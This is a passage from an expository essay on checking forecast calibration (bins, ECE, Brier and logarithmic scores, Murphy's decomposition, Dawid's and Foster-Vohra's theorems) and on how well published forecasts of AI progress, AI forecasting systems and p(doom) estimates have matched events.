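Rain was more common after higher forecasts, so the forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones. But it rained only half the time when he put the chance at 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

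The table sorts the forecasts into five ranges, or bins. Some grouping is usually necessary because a forecaster who says 61.3% today may never say it again, and a single outcome gives no useful frequency. But the choice of bins can change how well calibrated the forecasts appear. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with nine, ten and eleven bins.

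They recommend choosing the bins from the data. They sort the forecasts and assume that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. Wherever the observed frequency falls, an algorithm merges the neighbouring groups and uses their combined frequency, repeating this until no falls are left. They applied this method to a European weather model that runs 52 simulations and reports the share with rain. It rained on 12.5% of days when that share was between 17% and 38%, and on 48.1% of days when it was between 40% and 81%. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve could stray by chance, which is a long way with only 86 forecasts.

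### Expected calibration error

Researchers who want a single number for calibration often use expected calibration error (ECE), especially to test whether an AI model's confidence in its answers matches how often it is right. For each bin of forecasts with similar stated probabilities, they take the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts.

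Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 50 events and 30% to another 50, and ten events in each group happen. The frequency is 20% in both groups, so if each group has its own bin, each gap is 10 percentage points and the ECE is 10%. If a single bin covers 0% to 50%, the average forecast and the frequency are both 20%, and the ECE is zero because the errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports underestimates of this kind on real data, even with the customary 15 bins.

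Too many bins cause the opposite problem. A bin with a single 50% forecast has an observed frequency of either 0% or 100%, so its gap is 50 points however good the forecaster is. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), under certain assumptions the best number of bins grows only with the cube root of the number of test cases, so eight times as much data justifies about twice as many bins.

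*Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 using the confidence the model stated in its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Using 20 bins instead of 10 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. The model mostly used a few round numbers, such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary slightly could put many answers in a different bin. Two published ECEs are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same bins. Better estimators exist, but none can guarantee an accurate estimate of squared calibration error without assumptions about the data (*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, 2026).

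### Intervals for dates and quantities

Forecasters often give a date or a quantity as an interval. Dawid's example is a 75% probability that the day's highest temperature in Denver will be between 63 and 67°F. A forecaster's 75% intervals are calibrated if 75% of them contain the true value. Statisticians call this share the coverage of the intervals, and it is the frequency to compare with her credence of 75%.

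Medians allow a similar check, since half of the outcomes should come before them. If 16 out of 20 AI milestones arrive before a forecaster's median dates, the medians are probably too late. If the milestones were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see 16 or more early arrivals only about 0.6% of the time.

Forecasts of dates are hard to check while some of the milestones have yet to arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a median date of 2030, and three have arrived by 2028. Judging her only by those three would make her forecasts look too late, because any milestone that has arrived by 2028 came before her median. A fair check compares three out of ten with the probability she gave to arrival by 2028.

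A forecaster could also reach 75% coverage without knowing anything about the questions, by giving an absurdly wide interval for three out of four and an absurdly narrow one for the fourth. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) calls the traditional overall checks weak forms of reliability, so it applies additional checks to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, such as whether they were calibrated about inflation being above or below the 2% target.

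### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Scoring each forecast separately avoids the need for bins. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²). A forecaster's score is the average over all her forecasts. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

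Brier's original version of the score adds the squared error for "no rain" to the one for "rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern score. The ten forecasts in his example scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects to do best by stating her true credence. Suppose her credence is *p* and she states *x*. The score she expects is

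*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *x*, her expected Brier score is (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. She can change only the first term, which is smallest when she reports *p*. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to improve his score by claiming false certainty is "fooling nobody but himself". With a credence of 70%, for example, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 50% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

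Without the squaring, the score would lose this property. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The two scores differ most when an event happens that the forecaster considered very unlikely.

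| Stated probability of an event that then happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

If one forecaster puts a risk at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, their Brier scores will be nearly the same even if the event occurs. The logarithmic score separates them more, but it can let one surprise dominate a forecaster's record, because an event that occurs after a 0.1% forecast adds about the same penalty as ten forecasts of 50%.

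### Calibration error, discrimination and uncertainty

Whether a Brier score of 0.16 is good depends on the questions. The meteorologist Allan Murphy addressed this in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) by splitting the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate them, an analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability. Let *N* be the total number of forecasts and *b* the base rate, the share of all events that happened. Group *k* has *n*ₖ forecasts with stated probability *P*ₖ, and a share *f*ₖ of its events happened.

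- Calibration error is the sum over the groups of (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *P*ₖ)².
- Discrimination is the sum over the groups of (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *b*)².
- Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*).

Discrimination, which the scoring literature calls "resolution", is how far the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers an easier way to think about calibration error, discrimination and uncertainty. Calibration error is how much the score improves when each stated probability is replaced with how often the event happened when that probability was given. Discrimination is how much better these corrected forecasts score than always stating the base rate. Uncertainty is the score for always stating the base rate.

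In a hypothetical example, four forecasters assess the same 100 events. Three of them sort the events into the same two groups of 50, and the fourth treats all the events alike. Ten events happen in the first group and 40 in the second, so the overall base rate is 50%.

| Stated probabilities (first group, second group) | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
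| 20%, 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 10%, 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80%, 20% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The forecaster who says 10% and 90% is overconfident, but this makes her score only 0.01 worse. The one who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell the groups apart. The last forecaster assigns her probabilities to the wrong groups, yet her discrimination is as good as the best. A reader who noticed the pattern could swap her numbers and get a score of 0.16.

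Poor calibration is a less serious fault than poor discrimination because, as Zhu and Ebert explain, a statistician can correct calibration afterwards but cannot add discrimination that the forecasts lack. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, show that the correction also works as the forecasts come in. Replacing each forecast with the frequency at which the event has occurred so far after the same forecast will, in the long run, improve on the original Brier score by at least the calibration error. However, corrections fitted to past data look better on those data than they will later. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* points out that the Brier score decomposition likewise overestimates what recalibration could achieve.

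The first three forecasters have logarithmic scores of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.69, so they rank in the same order. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score has a decomposition of this kind.

The uncertainty term makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. If only 1% of the events in a set happen, someone who always says 1% will score 0.0099 with no discrimination. That is far better than 0.16, but only because the questions are easier.

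Murphy's formulas also assume that stated probabilities recur. If they all differ, each group contains one event, and the formulas count the entire Brier score as calibration error, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes. Binning avoids this problem, but the three parts then add up to the score of the bin averages, which may differ from the score of the actual forecasts.

### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

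Credences can be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, without matching events. However, Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who forecasts one day at a time, and learns each result before making the next forecast, must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run.

On every day that the forecaster says 30%, her credence in rain is 30%. She therefore expects rain on 30% of those days, and over an infinite series she assigns probability 1 to that long-run share. The same is true for any selection of those days that she can make without knowing the day's weather in advance, such as Tuesdays or days that follow rain.

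Dawid considered this bad news for the theory of coherence. Suppose that for years the temperature in Denver has been above the forecaster's median on 80% of days. Anyone else would say her medians are too low. But each day she gave a 50% probability to a temperature above the median, regardless of what had happened before, so she has to regard the record as an extremely unlikely coincidence. "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent," Dawid wrote. He thought a sensible person would recalibrate anyway and treat her own opinions as tentatively as the output of a statistical system that might be faulty.

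The statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not the pessimistic interpretation. To be coherent in Dawid's sense, a forecaster would need to list all the information she might ever receive and decide beforehand how she would respond to it, which no human can do. Kadane also pointed out that a finite run of results, however bad, does not contradict a claim about an infinite one.

On either view, a forecaster's belief that she is well calibrated is poor evidence that she is, since a coherent forecaster would believe this whatever her record. Oakes (1985) showed that no fixed forecasting method can guarantee calibration, because each one fails on some possible sequence of events.

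### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can improve her apparent calibration by choosing her questions. If 35 of her 50 forecasts of 80% come true, she is overconfident. If she then says 80% for 25 more events that are sure to happen, 60 of her 75 forecasts will have come true, which is exactly 80%. Her Brier score would be better if she said 100% for those 25 events, because the penalty for each is 0.04 at 80% and zero at 100%.

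*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can become calibrated on any sequence of events, provided that she chooses her forecasts partly at random. Without the randomness, an opponent who controlled the weather could keep her miscalibrated by making it rain whenever she gave rain a chance below 50% and keeping it dry whenever she gave it 50% or more.

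One proof treats forecasting as a game in which an opponent, Nature, picks the weather to make the calibration error as large as possible. If Nature had to reveal its strategy first, the forecaster could calculate each day's probability of rain and state it to the nearest percentage point, and her calibration error would be tiny in the long run. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a forecaster who may randomise can guarantee as good a result on average without seeing Nature's strategy, so there must be a randomised forecasting method that achieves this whatever the weather.

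Foster and Hart describe a simple way for a forecaster to stay well calibrated without predicting anything. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when she said 40%, and on fewer than 50% of the days when she said 50%. Rain today would improve her record if she says 50% and harm it if she says 40%, and a dry day would do the reverse. If she picks between the two forecasts at random, with the right odds, she can expect her overall record not to get noticeably worse whatever the weather. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because she is repairing her past record. They don't suggest that successful forecasters do it deliberately, but they think good calibration is too easy to achieve to be surprising.

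Better tests of calibration do not fully prevent people from passing without knowledge. Even if an examiner checks the forecasts separately on even days, after two dry days, or under any list of rules that a computer could apply, a suitable random method will still pass in the long run. Foster and Vohra also describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, which shows that someone with no knowledge can pass any test that gives its verdict after a finite time and reliably passes people who state the true probabilities.

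In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be judged by their Brier score. In their example, it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first scores 0 and the second 0.25.

The guarantee of calibration also depends on nobody changing the outcome in response to the day's forecast. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) considers an agent who sees each forecast and then makes the event happen only if the forecast was below 50%, so the error is always at least 50 percentage points. Forecasts of harm from AI can have a milder version of this problem. If a developer adds safeguards because of a published 40% chance of misuse, and no misuse follows, the forecast will count against the forecaster even though it was useful.

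### How many forecasts a check needs

In the example with a Brier score of 0.16, 40 of the 50 events forecast at 80% happened, which matches the forecast exactly. However, the Wilson interval for the long-run frequency runs from 67% to 89%, so 50 forecasts are too few to rule out noticeable overconfidence or underconfidence.

Correlated questions weaken the evidence further. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, all 20 milestones on a list will arrive by 2030, and if it is slow, none will. She coherently gives each milestone a 50% chance, but the share that arrives will be 100% or 0%, so she knows in advance that she will look badly calibrated on this list. Dawid's theorem does not apply, because she made all 20 forecasts before learning any of the results. The 20 forecasts are effectively one, since they all depend on whether progress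 is fast.

Most sets of questions are less extreme. If the outcomes of *N* questions have an average correlation of *r* with each other, they are worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent questions for estimating a frequency. With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 8.5, and adding more questions with the same average correlation could never bring it above 10. Similarly, a site that revises its forecast of one election every day for 100 days has 100 forecasts but only one outcome. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw bands around the diagonal that assume independent or at least exchangeable cases, and they warn that real forecasts may not satisfy this assumption.

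Checking calibration takes the most data when the probabilities are small. A forecaster who correctly gives 1% to each of 300 independent events has about a 5% chance of seeing none of them happen, and her forecasts would then seem too high. A model that fails 1% of the time has the same chance of passing 300 independent test runs. Forecasts that are too low can also look calibrated. If the true probability of each event were 2%, there would still be about a 15% chance that three or fewer happened, and three is the number expected at 1%. Few people have made 300 independent forecasts of 1%, let alone 300 about serious harm from AI.

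### What a good record is worth

If a forecaster has a good calibration record, readers can treat the forecaster's credence as a frequency within the set of questions tested. Foster and Hart give the example of a traveller who wants an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. If every city's forecasts are calibrated, he can use the same rule everywhere without knowing how the local forecasters work.

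A large online retailer reportedly had sales forecasts that were not calibrated, and the staff who ordered stock had learned to buy more than the forecasts suggested. When the company switched to a calibrated and much more accurate system, it lost money until the staff stopped ordering extra.

A forecaster can be calibrated over a whole set of questions but not over parts of it. Suppose she says 70% for each of 50 sports questions and 50 questions about AI. If 45 of the sports events and 25 of the AI events happen, she is perfectly calibrated overall, because 70 of the 100 events happened. But only half of the AI events did, so a reader who cares only about AI should take her 70% as 50%.

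Good calibration on one set of questions does not guarantee good calibration on others. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance to each of 400 largely independent events concerning AI test scores, and about 40 of them happened. If she gives 10% to similar events next year, a reader can reasonably expect about one in ten to happen, as long as the field has not changed too much. If she then gives a 10% chance to a cyberattack that causes $100 million of damage, her record is some evidence that she is careful with numbers. But it contains no cyberattacks, so the reader has no observed frequency to compare with that 10%.

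## How well AI forecasts have matched events

Several groups have compared forecasts of AI progress with what later happened. Some of the forecasts were probabilities, which readers can check for calibration. Others were predicted test scores, revenues or rates of progress. Many of these are also percentages, but a predicted test score of 14% is an estimate of the score, not a probability. It can be too high or too low, but readers can check its calibration only if the forecaster also said how confident they were.

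### Probabilities of AI milestones

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, lists the probabilities that participants gave to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

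| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen, so no single row proves a mistake. If the four results were independent, the probability of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If one burst of progress would produce all four, the superforecasters' probability for the set could be as high as 2.3%.

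Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts. Their better forecasts on climate technology seem to have offset their worse ones on AI. They expected less technical change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate only on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

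Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such algorithms. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

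*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, 2023) examined 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. Metaculus users' combined forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.207, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can score this poorly. Metaculus repeatedly simulated random outcomes, treating the crowd's average forecast on each question as the true probability, and the forecasts scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

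The result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration but doesn't demonstrate it. The simulation assumed that the 64 questions were independent. If many depended on the same advances, a calibrated crowd's score could vary more, and a score of 0.207 would be even weaker evidence for or against calibration.

For questions with a numerical answer, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score. This extends the Brier score to a whole distribution by scoring the probability the forecaster gave to the answer being below each possible value. The crowd scored 0.096, where lower is better, and Metaculus argued that this result was harder to explain by luck. *An examination of Metaculus’ resolved AI predictions*, an earlier check, found that forecasters had been too confident on questions without a yes-or-no answer, and that results had surprised them by being both higher and lower than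 they expected.

The AI Digest, an AI newsletter and website, asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, to forecast AI progress in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, but three outcomes are too few to measure calibration well. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, so the median forecast of 40% for persuasion can't be scored.

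### Predicted scores and revenues

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, has mostly forecast quantities. In November and December 2025, the institute asked panelists to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%.

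The 14% was the share of problems that the median expert expected the best model to solve, not the probability that the experts gave to something that then happened. To check their calibration, an analyst would need the probability each expert gave to a score of 33% or more in 2026, and even then would have only one outcome to compare those probabilities with.

The miss was also less dramatic than it looks, because the test was small. A reader pointed out in a comment that it had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so each extra problem adds almost seven percentage points. The 95% Wilson interval for that result is 15% to 58%, which makes the score a rough guide to how the model would do on similar problems. But the institute asked about the best published score, and the median expert's forecast of that was clearly too low. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated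 it* (Todd, 2026) gives an even higher best score for the end of 2025, 53%.

In April and May 2026, LEAP's panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure for any model by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, when the longest at the survey's opening was 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Most of the increase that the panel expected over eight months had happened within three weeks.

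The AI Digest's respondents did better at forecasting test scores. They could also give an 80% interval for each quantity, which makes it possible to check their calibration.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
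| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the result when each is counted equally, which is close to the intended 80%. But the intervals cover only seven outcomes. If the companies had earned $20 billion, many more of the revenue intervals would have contained the result, even with the same forecasts. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its article, which may affect the figure for that row.

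The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, but revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it gives a date for each event but usually no probability. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks 15 of its quantitative predictions and concludes that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is the ratio of the actual pace to the predicted pace, not the share of predictions that came true or the probability that the scenario was right.

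A ratio like this depends on how the grader measures progress. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when the group made its prediction, and the group expected 85% by mid-2025. It counted the actual best score as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. On the simplest calculation, models gained 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, which is 19% of the predicted pace. An outsider's review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), gives the same model's score as 80%, which would put the pace at 62%.

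The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The mean over all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The graders preferred to average within each category first, which gave between 58% and 66%, because they think computing power is easier to predict than what AI companies can do with it.

Two other grades reflect errors in the original forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph AI Futures Project had published, but that graph contained a mistake. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's 2025 model. The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was very low, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been at the start of 2025. The group explained to a reader that it had published *AI 2027* before METR's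 trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. One reader took a grade of 17% to mean that the speed-up was 17% of what the group had predicted, and a grader explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the figure described the pace of progress.

The group used the 65% to adjust its dates. In the scenario, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group gave no probability for either range.

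The pace ratio has since risen to between 70% and 90%, according to Todd, who cites the group's August 2026 update. Revenue has exceeded the scenario's forecast, which had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

### Language models as forecasters

Developers now build AI systems that make forecasts, usually by giving language models tools to search for news and combining several answers. Whether these systems match skilled humans depends on which humans and which questions the testers choose. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Three months later, Metaculus (2026) launched its own test, FutureEval, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI,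 and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from the company Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The 41% is not the probability that they are equally accurate. A test with too few questions would also fail to find a difference, even if one existed.

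ForecastBench has two types of question. Dataset questions ask about figures such as share prices and economic statistics, where computers have an advantage because they can look up a lot of data. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often need judgement about a unique event. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute called a first.

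Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and so has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment adds that the resolved questions skew towards the shortest time horizons.

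Another objection is that the systems may have added little to information they already had. Forecasters on market questions see the current market price, which is itself a forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 ForecastBench entrants had scored worse than they would have by copying that price. After allowing for the number of entrants tested, the analysis found none that had convincingly beaten it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median both came close, so their parity on these questions may largely mean that both roughly matched the market.

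On September 5th, 2026, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. AI systems also came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

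Winning a contest or matching superforecasters' scores is evidence of accuracy, but a poorly calibrated system can do either if it has good discrimination. There is some evidence that AI systems' stated probabilities need correcting. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a research review, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts each stated probability into a corrected one. If the bots had already been calibrated, it should have made almost no difference. The improvement corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the stated probability and the observed frequency (√0.016 ≈ 0.126).

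That is a large error for someone deciding how to respond to a 10% risk, though developers can correct much of it. *Telling the Future* also says that AI forecasters, like human forecasters, are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

### Errors in one direction

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. His own predictions for LEAP were more aggressive than most, but he still expected a score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

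The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, but mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof. That summer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one within the year at 5%.

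Some forecasts erred in the other direction. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and public concern about AI, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures in 2025. Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Underestimation is clearest for test scores and revenue. Moving every AI forecast earlier would have made the forecasts of wider social effects less accurate.

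Astral Codex Ten describes a dispute over how to interpret forecasts that underestimated AI progress. Some forecasting experts treat the misses as one large correlated error. If progress between 2022 and 2026 was faster than expected for a single reason, forecasts of many different tests would all have been too low. Twenty test scores with an average correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much evidence as two independent scores. On this view, forecasters had bad luck once or twice and should not expect it to continue.

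Others suspect the usual forecasting method works badly for AI. Good forecasters generally start from how often similar things have happened, adjust slightly, and distrust big theories. But in AI, forecasters have often done better by relying on the big theory that performance improves predictably as developers use more computing power.

The timing of the misses is some evidence that they weren't a single accident. In September 2025, the institute published its finding that forecasters had underestimated AI. Two months later, LEAP's experts made LiveCodeBench forecasts that were again too low, as were the panel's time-horizon forecasts the following spring. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in one person's January forecasts, including a time horizon that already looked clearly too conservative by early March. Yet the AI Digest's respondents were nearly right about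 most test scores in 2025, so people can at least sometimes forecast AI well a year ahead. Todd says his forecasts improved once he accepted that the faster trend since 2024 would continue.

### From months to decades

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term estimates to believe.

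The tournament's results don't rule out a modest correlation between forecasting skill and lower estimates of risk. Scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which weakens any correlation between those scores and risk estimates. If the true correlation were 0.3 but skill explained only 20% of the variation in scores, the correlation in the data would be about 0.3 × √0.2, or 0.13, which is too small to be statistically significant with 169 people.

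The AI Digest's survey gives a similar result for views about when AI will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected this by 2030 were slightly less accurate in forecasting the AI research test results than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People who disagree widely about the 2030s can make much the same forecast for next December, in which case that month's results cannot settle their disagreement.

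Some evidence suggests that forecasters retain skill when predicting further ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Astral Codex Ten also mentions an encouraging study of 25-year forecasts made by humans. Capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough to be tested over such periods.

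Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Metaculus makes a related point about its own record. A forecaster who misunderstands the supply of computer chips will probably misjudge when AGI arrives, but understanding chips may not be enough to get the date right.

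Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, put AGI in the 2050s, based on estimates of how much computation it would need and how quickly developers would get it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says she was right that growing computing power would drive progress, but considers her date about twenty years too late. AGI by her definition has not arrived, so that judgment compares her forecast with other people's current forecasts. Cotra moved her date to 2040 in 2022. She later did very well at forecasting over one year, coming third among the 421 people in the AI Digest's survey.

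AI systems can easily produce probabilities that nobody can check for years. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a November article in Astral Codex Ten, describes one that took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The conditional questions that matter for policy may be harder for these systems. About a year before the article, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI forecasters significantly worse at "if this happens, how likely is that?" than at ordinary questions. Its researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

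The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts, who gave it nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters only slightly, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

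## Whether a probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is informative

Researchers, forecasters and company leaders publish probabilities that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". If extinction happened, nobody would be left to check these forecasts. Their critics include both people who think the danger is exaggerated and people who expect disaster.

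### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments acting on the probabilities of AI extinction put forward so far, though they do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with a reference class, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and nobody has any of these for AI extinction.

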